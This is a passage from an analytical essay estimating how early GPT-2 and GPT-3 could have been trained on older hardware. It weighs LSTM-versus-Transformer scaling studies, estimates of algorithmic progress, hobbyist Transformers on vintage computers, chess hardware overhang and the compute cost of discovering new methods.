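The estimates so far assume the methods of 2019 and 2020. Later methods would have made the old hardware go further, and Andrej Karpathy has measured by how much for GPT-2. His *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. He reports matching GPT-2 in about three hours on one computer with eight modern GPUs, for $73. He compares the models by a combined score on 22 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. The new model scores slightly higher, though it may not be better at everything.

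Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for the 600-fold fall in cost. Only some of these improvements would have helped someone in the past, who would still have had old chips. According to the documentation of *nanochat*, his program for such experiments, training takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 25 times less than Dynomight's round figure for GPT-2, or 5 to 60 times less using the lowest and highest estimates. The rest of the saving comes from cheaper chips and more efficient use of them.

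A training run of 4 × 10^19 FLOP would have taken BlueGene/L 40 hours at its Linpack speed. In 2008, a laboratory would have needed 21 Tesla C1060 cards for three months, costing about $35,000. In 2011, nine GTX 580s would have been enough, for less than $6,000. In theory, then, a university group could have had a model as good as GPT-2 about eleven years early.

But part of the factor of 25 comes from training text that nobody could have had in 2008. Karpathy first used FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. Its makers selected the pages with a program trained on a large language model's ratings, so the data depend on a successor of the system we are trying to move back in time. In March 2026, switching to another modern collection, with everything else apparently the same, cut the training time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and the cost to about $48. The total contribution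 of modern data could be much larger, but nobody seems to have trained Karpathy's program on web text from before 2008 to find out. If old text multiplied the necessary compute by two and a half, for example, the 2008 laboratory would have needed 52 cards, at about $88,000, which is still a tenth of the price with GPT-2's original methods.

Karpathy's account also suggests how much trial and error goes into a short recipe. He tests most ideas on a small model that trains in about five minutes. Many of them also work at full size, but not all, and he warns that settings tuned on a small model can be wrong for a large one. Each of his GPUs does about a thousand times as much arithmetic per second as a GTX 580 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, so eight of the old cards would need almost four days for each five-minute test. A group in 2011 could have run the finished recipe on a small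 budget, but it could have run fewer than a hundred of these tests in a year on the same machine.

### How early, and on whose budget

Given the full recipe in the 2020 paper, how early GPT-3 could have been trained depends almost entirely on the budget. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, a chip released in 2017, and enough web text was available by then, so a laboratory with a budget like OpenAI's could have trained the model in 2018, two years early. A company willing to spend $60 million to $110 million could have done it in 2012 or 2013, seven or eight years early, and a government could have used the supercomputers Titan or Tianhe-2 at about the same time. The earliest possible date is around 2009. The graphics cards of that period would have cost $280 million and the whole system perhaps half a billion, less than twice the price of BlueGene/L. But only a company like Google had enough text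 then, and perhaps nobody could have made 162,000 primitive cards work as one machine.

A government could have trained GPT-2 with the original recipe in 2005 or 2006, thirteen or fourteen years early, if it could have collected decent text. A company or a rich laboratory could have done so in 2008 or 2009 with about a million dollars' worth of graphics cards. With the methods of 2026, an ordinary university department could have afforded it then too.

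**If researchers had known only that it works**, they would have had to invent the Transformer or pay the extra cost of using LSTMs. To train a network with 96 layers, they would also have needed something like the residual connections that Google later added to its translator. Each full-sized attempt at GPT-2 in 2011 would have needed about $130,000 worth of cards, which the team could have reused for the next attempt. A confident group could have afforded several failures, so a date between 2012 and 2016 seems plausible, three to seven years early. Failed attempts at GPT-3 would have been ruinously expensive at 2012 prices. It would most likely have been trained between 2015 and 2018, two to five years early, when chips were cheaper and the tools for dividing a network were better. These ranges are judgements, and the dates would be later if the old designs worked badly at large scale.

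A larger budget alone would have changed little before 2018. Google's language researchers already had thousands of machines and trillions of words in 2007, and they used them to count more n-grams. By 2013 Google was using the machines to train models that predicted yes-or-no outcomes. More money would have bought larger models of the same kinds. This changed in 2018, when OpenAI trained its first GPT model, with about 100 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and by early 2020 other companies had reached 17 billion. With more money, researchers might have skipped some of these steps and trained GPT-2 in late 2018 and GPT-3 in the second half of 2019, each less than a year early.

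## Old methods at large scale, and new methods on old machines

The dates for GPT-3 rest on two guesses. A team without the Transformer would probably have used LSTMs, and nobody at the time knew how well those would work at GPT-3's scale. A team that had the later methods would have run them on slower computers, where they might have helped less. Researchers can now test both guesses by training old designs with more compute than their inventors had, and by running new methods on old machines or with little compute.

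### LSTMs against Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers and LSTMs to predict the next token of text from the same collection of web pages. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter and searched separately for each design's best learning rate, which sets the size of each correction.

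They scored the models by their loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 means a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1 in 80. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. These ratios are compute-equivalent gains. If an old method with compute C performs as well as a new method with compute C / f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. For many improvements f(C) is constant, but for the Transformer it grows with C, so the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement.

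The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their results show how fast it grows:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the training budgets of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and estimate that an LSTM would have needed 77 times as much compute.

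If the curves are also extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross somewhere around 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. Nobody has checked that the curves hold at such small scales, but even at 10^16 FLOP the Transformer's advantage is less than tenfold.

This helps to explain why LSTMs were good enough for translation. Each of the 2014 networks took about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a scale at which the LSTM's disadvantage was large but manageable. GPT-3 took about 140,000 times as much. If the gap had been a constant factor of eight, researchers could have used eight times as much compute for an LSTM or waited a few years. Because the gap grows with scale, a design that is adequate for one breakthrough can be far too inefficient for a larger one.

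### What the gap costs in years and dollars

If a team's available compute grows by a factor of g each year, making up a 77-fold penalty takes ln 77 ÷ ln g years. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, making up the penalty takes 3.1 years.

That growth came mostly from higher spending. A team on a fixed budget has to wait for cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. At that rate, making up for the same penalty would take 16.6 years, or 12.5 if prices halve every two years. So using LSTMs would have delayed a field with flat budgets by more than a decade, compared with three years for one with rapidly growing budgets.

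An LSTM as good as GPT-2 would have needed between $10 million and $46 million of graphics cards in 2011, which Google could have paid but a university could not. With the original Transformer recipe, the cards for one full-sized attempt would have cost about $130,000. The LSTM's penalty is 77 at 2017 compute budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352 at 2023 budgets (against Transformers that divide their compute as GPT-3's generation did). GPT-2's compute lies between those budgets, so multiplying $130,000 by each penalty gives the range.

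A 352-fold penalty would have raised the cost of GPT-3's computing in 2020 from $5 million to about $1.8 billion. The true penalty would probably have been higher, because GPT-3 used 24 times as much compute as the budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352. Gwern rightly expected recurrent networks to cost much more to train, but on these figures the extra cost would have ruled out the project. A team that knew only that large language models work would have had to find the Transformer, or some other design better than the LSTM, before it could train GPT-3. That makes a date late in the 2015 to 2018 range more likely than an early one.

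### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

The Transformer was only one of hundreds of improvements that researchers published in those years. If the others had added up to a large gain, a team in 2012 would have lacked much more than one good idea. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to measure the total. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores on three standard collections of text, and fitted a formula of this form:

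loss = A × e^(−a × (Y − Y₀)) ÷ N^α + B × e^(−b × (Y − Y₀)) ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are fitted constants. With N and D fixed, the predicted loss still falls from year to year, which Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 22,000.

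Gundlach and colleagues did not find a gain anywhere near a factor of 22,000 in small models. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. The modern way of marking each token's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, for example, and the modern training procedure cut it by 1.67. No single component reached a factor of two. All the separate gains, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9.

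They compare the shortfall to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping components one at a time therefore exaggerates each one's contribution. When the team restored four old components together, the result needed only a third more compute than the modern version. By this measure, the Transformer of 2017 was already close to its later form.

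Most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. At the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these factors:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else in their estimate | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The middle entry corrects a mistake in how models of GPT-3's generation were scaled. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction cuts the compute for the largest models by a factor of two to four. A team that knew this in 2012 could have matched GPT-3 for perhaps $15 million to $55 million instead of $60 million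 to $110 million, though it would have needed more text.

The total of 3,360 still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this could come from better data, innovations they did not study or errors in their curves. The method used to estimate the 22,000 may also have inflated it. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose Transformers beat LSTMs by a factor of N at the scale of 2018 and by 10N at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves the Transformer meanwhile. A formula that attributes every unexplained improvement to the passage of time would still show a tenfold gain in methods after 2018. Ho and colleagues did try formulas in which different designs improve with scale at different rates, and these predicted the data almost as well as the simpler one they chose.

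Whether a system could have been built earlier depends as much on the size of the computer as on which methods were known. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress they studied could amount to only about a 20-fold gain for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP. Having all the later methods would thus have been equivalent to having thousands of times more compute for a company with a 2023 budget, but only about 20 times more for a laboratory with a small computer.

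### Was there little else to discover?

Byrnes draws the stronger conclusion that, apart from the Transformer and sensible settings for it, improvements to the learning method have probably cut training compute less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against Karpathy's 600-fold saving on GPT-2, which he splits into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to show that his account is consistent with the total. If they are about right, the largest source of the saving was better data, which a 2008 team could not have had.

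Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and readers of his post objected to several of his claims. One reader listed about 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer that may by itself give a twofold improvement. A co-author of the study replied that most of these came after mid-2023, where their study ends. The same critic pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two public models from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much book text, so the advantage could just as easily come from data as from secret methods. Neither can settle this with published results. Another reader worried that small experiments miss improvements that only help large models, which is a reasonable objection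 to Byrnes's estimate of less than tenfold.

Byrnes cares about the answer because it bears on an older argument about how quickly people find good methods once they have the hardware. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined giving bright graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the technology of 2017 except its AI. He thought it plausible that 20 of them could come close to the state of the art in three years. If he is right, missing know-how delayed the breakthroughs by a few years at most, and the rest of the delay came from waiting for hardware, data and software tools. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports this view somewhat, but he makes an exception for ideas as new as the Transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

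### How far to trust the LSTM's curve

The largest Transformer in the experiment had about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. Even the 29-fold gap seems to involve some extrapolation. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss, but training an LSTM with 20.5 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter would have used only about 10^17.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepts that some methods gain more at scale, but he objects to how far the curves are extrapolated. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he describes an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Sensitivity tests by Gundlach and colleagues support his concern. When the difference between the two exponents is made 25% smaller or larger than measured, with the curves still matching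 the data at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. The paper's figure for the gap at 2017 budgets has also changed between versions. It is 77 in the revised text, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 91.

That 2017 figure has some independent support. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI (2020) compared the original Transformer with the 2014 translator that Sutskever and colleagues built from LSTMs. The Transformer beat the older system at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. Both were full-sized, carefully tuned systems, so this comparison avoids the problem of tiny models. But the 61-fold reduction also includes three years of other improvements, so the Transformer's own share must be somewhat smaller.

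A more serious doubt concerns the LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues chose. It had a single layer, because two layers did worse at every size they tried, and its training signal reached back only 32 tokens. That may be right for a network with a few million parameters, but a team aiming for GPT-3 would have used many layers, as Google did in its translator, and would have spent years finding the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs and grant that a thorough search might narrow the gap.

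Recent work on the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, shows how much a better design could have changed. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest runs used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The xLSTM had lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget. Sepp Hochreiter, a co-author, co-invented the LSTM and has an interest in its success, but 672 training runs are much stronger evidence about large models than Gundlach and colleagues' small runs.

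A recurrent network can therefore keep up with a Transformer at large scale, but this does not show that the LSTM of 2012 could have done so. The xLSTM drops the link between steps that forces an ordinary LSTM to read a text in order, so it can process all positions at once during training. It also has the same kind of ordinary layers as a Transformer between its memory layers, and it is trained with recent methods on carefully filtered text. The comparison also slightly favours the xLSTM, because Beck and colleagues mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens. At that length, a Transformer's attention, which compares every token with every other, takes a great deal of computation.

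This is mildly encouraging for the known-to-work counterfactual. A team trying to improve the LSTM would not have needed to discover the Transformer itself, since at least one other good design existed. But the team would have had to find that design, and researchers who had the Transformer as an example did not find it until the 2020s.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

The opposite experiment keeps the old resources and brings in new methods, as Karpathy did in 2022 when he reran LeCun's digit-reading network. The network has 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

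The original network got 102 of 2,007 test digits wrong. The original pictures are lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, and his copy of the network got 82 wrong. He then added later techniques one after another.

| Change, on top of the earlier ones | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| A modern measure of error for training | 87 |
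| A modern training procedure | 72 |
| Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 32 |
| About seven times as many training pictures | 24 |

Without the extra pictures, 33 years of new methods cut the mistakes by about 60%. They also made training almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days if it had been run on the 1989 workstation. None of these methods in itself needs a fast computer, so LeCun's laboratory could have used them to improve its results within two weeks if it had known about them.

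After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a miniature Transformer for pictures, but it did worse than the old design. He concluded that further progress would need a larger network, which a 1989 computer could not have trained in a reasonable time. Many later inventions, such as residual connections, exist mainly to make very large networks trainable and do nothing for a network of four layers. ReLUs on their own also barely changed Karpathy's results, though AlexNet's smaller test network learned six times faster with them.

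This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the new methods brought a useful but limited gain in small language models. But reading digits is an easy task, and a program that already gets 95% of them right has less room to improve than one that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

### Chess on old home computers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because a chess program from one year can run on a computer from another. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked what computer a modern program would have needed to do the same. He tested Stockfish 8, a strong conventional program that runs on ordinary processors. He made it play thousands of games against versions of itself with less time per move, which has the same effect as a slower computer. He concluded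 that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he revised that date using direct measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on old processors, instead of estimates from general ratings of their speed. He found that Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. The programs people actually had on home computers reached that level in about 2006, so better methods made a difference of roughly ten years. Hippke warns that his match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few.

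The advantage shrinks on slower machines. Elo points measure chess strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. At Stockfish's full speed, halving its thinking time lowered its rating by only 14 points. Near the bottom of Hippke's range, a halving lowered it by 335. On a computer from the 1980s, no program can look far enough ahead for clever methods to make much difference.

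Slow hardware limits neural networks even more. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network. On a late-1990s home computer, it needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to play equally well, and on some older machines a large network would not run at all.

These results cover only the computing needed to play. Stockfish's developers test each change to the program by playing thousands of quick games, which nobody could have done in 1997 on the computers fast enough to run the finished program. Training a neural network for chess takes far more computing than this testing. The ten-year estimate therefore applies to the full-recipe counterfactual, in which someone hands over an already tuned program.

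### AlexNet with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute AlexNet's result needed as methods improved. They trained later image-recognition networks on only ImageNet's pictures until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. At the usual pace, computing would have become only 11 times cheaper over the same years.

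Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2019 method would have needed about 1.1 × 10^16. An ordinary processor that achieved a billion FLOP/s, a plausible speed for 2006, could have finished in four months, so a laboratory would hardly have needed graphics cards. Two GeForce 8800 GTX cards could have finished in about half a day. But the training pictures would still not have been available until 2009 unless someone had collected them earlier, so the better methods would not have changed the feasibility date much for an ordinary laboratory.

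The saving would have made more difference in translation. A university with 2008 graphics cards would have needed about six months to train all five of the 2014 LSTMs. If the Transformer cut this by the factor of 61 that Hernandez and Brown report, training would have taken three days, and a team could have tried many versions in a year. The same saving would not have been enough in 1997. On a workstation of that year, the five LSTMs would have taken about 7,000 years to train, and a Transformer would still have taken more than a century.

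Hernandez and Brown point out that their method cannot measure the most important step, which is achieving a result for the first time. It measures only how much less computation later systems needed to match that result. Before 2012, nobody could have used it to measure how far the known techniques were from AlexNet's accuracy, because none of them had reached it. Their figures also count only the final training run. The search for a more efficient design may itself take a lot of computation, so we cannot infer from the 44-fold reduction how much would have been needed to find the 2019 design on older computers.

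### Transformers on a PDP-11 and a Macintosh

In 2026, two hobbyists took the full-recipe counterfactual to an extreme by training Transformers on very old machines. One of them, dbrll, used a PDP-11 to train a Transformer with 1,216 parameters to output eight digits in reverse order. The first version, written in Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours to train. dbrll then rewrote it in the machine's own low-level language and chose a separate learning rate for each part of the network, which cut training to 350 steps and five and a half minutes. The program fits into 32 kilobytes of memory. The network has one attention layer and leaves out the ordinary layers that hold most of GPT-3's parameters.

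The other project, hammer32's *MacMind*, runs on a 1989 Macintosh and also has 1,216 parameters. It learns a different fixed rearrangement of eight digits. The author wrote it entirely in HyperTalk, a simple language that Apple supplied for making interactive documents. The author thinks people could have built such a model at the time. Backpropagation was already well known, and only the idea of attention was missing.

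Both programs show that the Transformer's arithmetic is simple enough for a 1970s computer, and that its training procedure works on one without modern number formats or software libraries. A skilled programmer at the time could have made it run if given the design.

The task, however, is very simple. In both cases, where each digit belongs in the output depends only on its position in the input, so the network has to learn eight connections and no facts. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* observes that an ordinary program can easily reverse digits, so the demonstration would hardly have persuaded anyone in 1975 to build a larger network. A language model has to learn vocabulary, grammar and a great deal about the world, which takes many more parameters and much more text.

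The amount of arithmetic shows how far apart the two tasks are. At six operations per parameter and token, 350 steps with eight digits each come to

6 × 1,216 × 8 × 350 ≈ 2 × 10^7 operations.

The PDP-11 did this in 330 seconds, at about 60,000 operations per second. At that speed, AlexNet would have taken about 250,000 years to train and GPT-2 about 500 million years. Even a 20-fold gain from better methods would make no practical difference. GPT-2's training text was also more than a million times larger than the machine's memory.

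Supercomputers are a better case, and dbrll has estimated what two of them could have trained. By one of these estimates, a four-processor Cray X-MP from 1984, sustaining up to a billion FLOP/s, could have trained a language model with 7 to 10 million parameters in six months. The arithmetic is correct, since six months at that speed gives about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 260 million tokens.

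Gundlach and colleagues trained models of this size, so their results show what half a year on the Cray would have produced. The fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.6, which means the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 1 in 100. Extended to GPT-2's compute, the curve gives about 1 in 17. The Cray's model would have picked up common words and short phrases, but it would not have written a useful paragraph. The 260 million tokens, about a gigabyte of text, would also have been a problem, since the Canadian parliamentary collection that IBM used nine years later was probably several times smaller.

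The other estimate is that a Cray T3E from the mid-1990s could have handled the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's dataset, would take about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, would have needed twelve weeks at full speed, and a T3E would have needed longer. That is possible for a patient government laboratory that already knew the complete method. But the full GPT-2 has twelve times as many parameters. In 1995 the Transformer did not exist, as dbrll says, and nobody had 40 gigabytes of varied, readable web pages to train either version on.

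## Could the ideas have been found without the later computers?

Everyone who has trained a Transformer on an old machine knew beforehand that the design works, but its inventors had to find that out by experiment. If finding a method takes about as much compute as people later use to exploit it, then only someone who already knew the method could have used the machines of 2008 or 2012 for GPT-3. If finding it takes much less compute, researchers could have found it years earlier on the machines they had, and we have to ask why they didn't.

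### What the published experiments cost

The best data on this come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which covers 36 improvements to the training of language models. Barnett took the improvements from the published descriptions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading 2024 models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used in all the reported experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware. He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by capping researchers' compute, but the same figures show what researchers could have done with the less powerful computers of the past.

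About half of the improvements fit within the training compute of GPT-2. About half also fit on a machine with eight H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. That second limit is looser than it sounds. By Barnett's figures, eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as 5,000 GTX 580 cards at full speed, and that many cards would have cost about $3 million in 2011. (The H100's rating is for less precise arithmetic, so the comparison is rough.)

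The Transformer is among the cheap ones. Barnett puts all the experiments in the 2017 paper, including the tests of variants, at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. On eight GTX 580s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would have taken

4 × 10^19 ÷ (8 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 7.9 million seconds, or three months.

The eight cards cost about $5,000. Eight Tesla C1060s from 2008 would have taken almost eight months. The next table gives the same calculation for some of Barnett's other entries.

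| Improvement | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Time on eight GTX 580s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into fragments | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 3 weeks |
| AdamW, a training procedure | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6 weeks |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3 months |
| Rotary position embedding, which marks the order of the tokens | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |
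| FlashAttention, a faster routine for attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 4 years |
| Tensor parallelism for large Transformers | 2019 | 7.0 × 10^22 | 440 years |
| DeepMind's study of how to divide compute between parameters and text | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 660 years |

Nine of the 36 improvements used negligible computation, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and can be checked in a few training steps. Of the other 27, six each required experiments that a laboratory with eight GTX 580s could have repeated within a year. These six include important discoveries such as the Transformer, byte-pair encoding and AdamW.

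GPT-3 also needed some of the ideas that took a lot of computation to develop. Tensor parallelism gives mathematically the same result as training on one very large chip, so a team could have tested it with far less arithmetic than its inventors used, but the test would still have required many chips. Several of the improvements that took negligible computation also required many chips. Their inventors used machines rated at 5 × 10^15 to almost 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned to keep thousands of chips working together without having that many.

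Scaling studies are expensive for a different reason: researchers have to train large models to find out how they behave. DeepMind's study took a third as much compute as GPT-3. In 2011 it would have occupied about 21,000 GTX 580s for three months, and the cards would have cost $13 million. A cheaper study could have shown that the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as models grew, and a bold researcher could have extended the curve. But nobody could have predicted from that curve that GPT-3 would be able to pick up new tasks from a few examples.

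### The experiments that never reached print

Barnett's main reservation is that papers report successes, so his totals leave out failed attempts and early explorations. He calls the totals a lower bound on the compute that researchers used.

AlexNet gives some idea of how large the missing part can be. If Krizhevsky's computer had never stopped during his year of adjusting and retraining the network, it would have performed about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 70 times as much as the final run and nearly as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. The search for AlexNet still cost little money, because it used one gaming computer run by one student, even though it took many times more computation than the final run.

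If the whole search for the Transformer took ten times as much compute as the published experiments, which is a guess, eight GTX 580s would have needed two and a half years. Eighty cards would have needed three months and cost $50,000. In 2011 a university would have struggled to afford that, but Google could have paid it easily. The discovery would have been too expensive for a large company only if the search took at least a thousand times as much compute as the published experiments.

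Barnett's figures also leave out the earlier work that each paper builds on. The Transformer's inventors already had attention, residual connections and several years of other people's neural translators to learn from. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for one of the rival systems in the Transformer paper, 30 times Barnett's total for the Transformer. A team in 2012 would have had to find the earlier steps itself, but it would only have had to beat a phrase-based system, which was easier competition.

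Barnett's figures may understate the computation an idea needs, because checking that it still works at large scale often takes much more than the first paper used, and this usually happens in later papers that he did not count. But the figures may also be well above what was needed, because researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner. The trend in his data fits this second possibility. Among the improvements that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. Perhaps the ideas that needed little computation were running out, or perhaps researchers used whatever machines they had. Barnett finds that papers from groups with faster hardware also used more computation, as one would expect if the latter explanation is at least partly right.

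However economical they were, researchers could not have searched for GPT-3 as Krizhevsky searched for AlexNet, because seventy full-size attempts would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Brown and colleagues found a mistake in how they had removed test questions from the training text, but reported that they could not afford to train the model again. When researchers can't repeat full-size training runs, they have to do nearly all their research on small models and hope that the results carry over.

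### Ideas that look useless on a small computer

Results from small experiments sometimes don't carry over to larger ones. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish improvements that help about equally at any scale from those whose benefit depends on scale. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, cuts it by a factor of 7 to 11. They class both as scale-dependent. The two improvements for which they estimate a real saving at every scale, rotary position embedding and layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range), save a factor of only about 1.7 each. On these estimates, a small laboratory is most likely to miss the improvements that save the most compute.

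They tested part of this on scaled-down copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, a twelfth of what full-size GPT-2 needs to finish training. They then compared how many steps each version took to reach the same loss. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains, where a figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
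|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A researcher who tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have concluded that it almost doubles the computation needed for training. That would have been a good reason to drop it, but GPT-3 uses a form of it in every other layer.

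The experiment is weak evidence for the general pattern, though. The two scale-dependent changes stopped doing harm in the larger model, but neither clearly helped, so the predicted benefit would appear only in models larger than Sanderson and colleagues could test. The gains that are supposed to be the same at every scale shrank by almost half between the two model sizes. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's formula should give a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96.

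The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give a rough idea of when the Transformer's advantage would have become visible. On a researcher's workstation of 1997, an LSTM trained for two weeks would have been about as good as a Transformer trained for eight days. Even if the curves hold at so small a scale, a lucky choice of settings could easily produce a difference of that size. On AlexNet's two graphics cards, an LSTM trained for two weeks would have been about as good as a Transformer trained for half a day. So a researcher who tried the design in the 1990s might well have abandoned it, while one who tried it after about 2008, when cards of roughly that power appeared, would have noticed its advantage.

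Other recent improvements can be detected with modest hardware. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and public text collections from different years. Each model used at most 10^19 FLOP, which eight GTX 580s could have performed in 23 days. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At that scale, the recipes of 2025 were 3.7 times as efficient as those of 2019, and the newer text collections made training 12 times as efficient. A small laboratory could thus have recognised better text. Producing it would have been harder, because filters like the one behind FineWeb-edu depend on large language models.

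### Ideas that waited

Attention has a close relative from 1991. That year Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in which a "slow" network keeps reprogramming a "fast" one. For each input i, the slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key k_i and a value v_i. The program multiplies every number in the one by every number in the other and adds the resulting table to the fast network's weights, W. When the fast network then receives a list q, its output is

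W q = Σ_i (k_i · q) × v_i

where k_i · q measures how well key i matches q. The output is a blend of all the earlier values, in which the values with the best-matching keys count most. A Transformer's attention does the same thing, except that it first turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. Schmidhuber and two colleagues pointed out the correspondence in 2021. He has an interest in the claim, but the algebra is correct.

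So the Transformer's central operation, or something very close to it, was published 26 years before the Transformer. But much was still missing. The 2017 design stacks many attention layers, each followed by ordinary layers, and relies on residual connections and layer normalisation to make the stack trainable. By the figures Sanderson and colleagues quote, the smaller translator in the Transformer paper took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, which would have taken a 1997 workstation about 2,000 years. The advantage of working in parallel was also hard to see on the hardware of the time, because a single processor has to do the steps one after another anyway.

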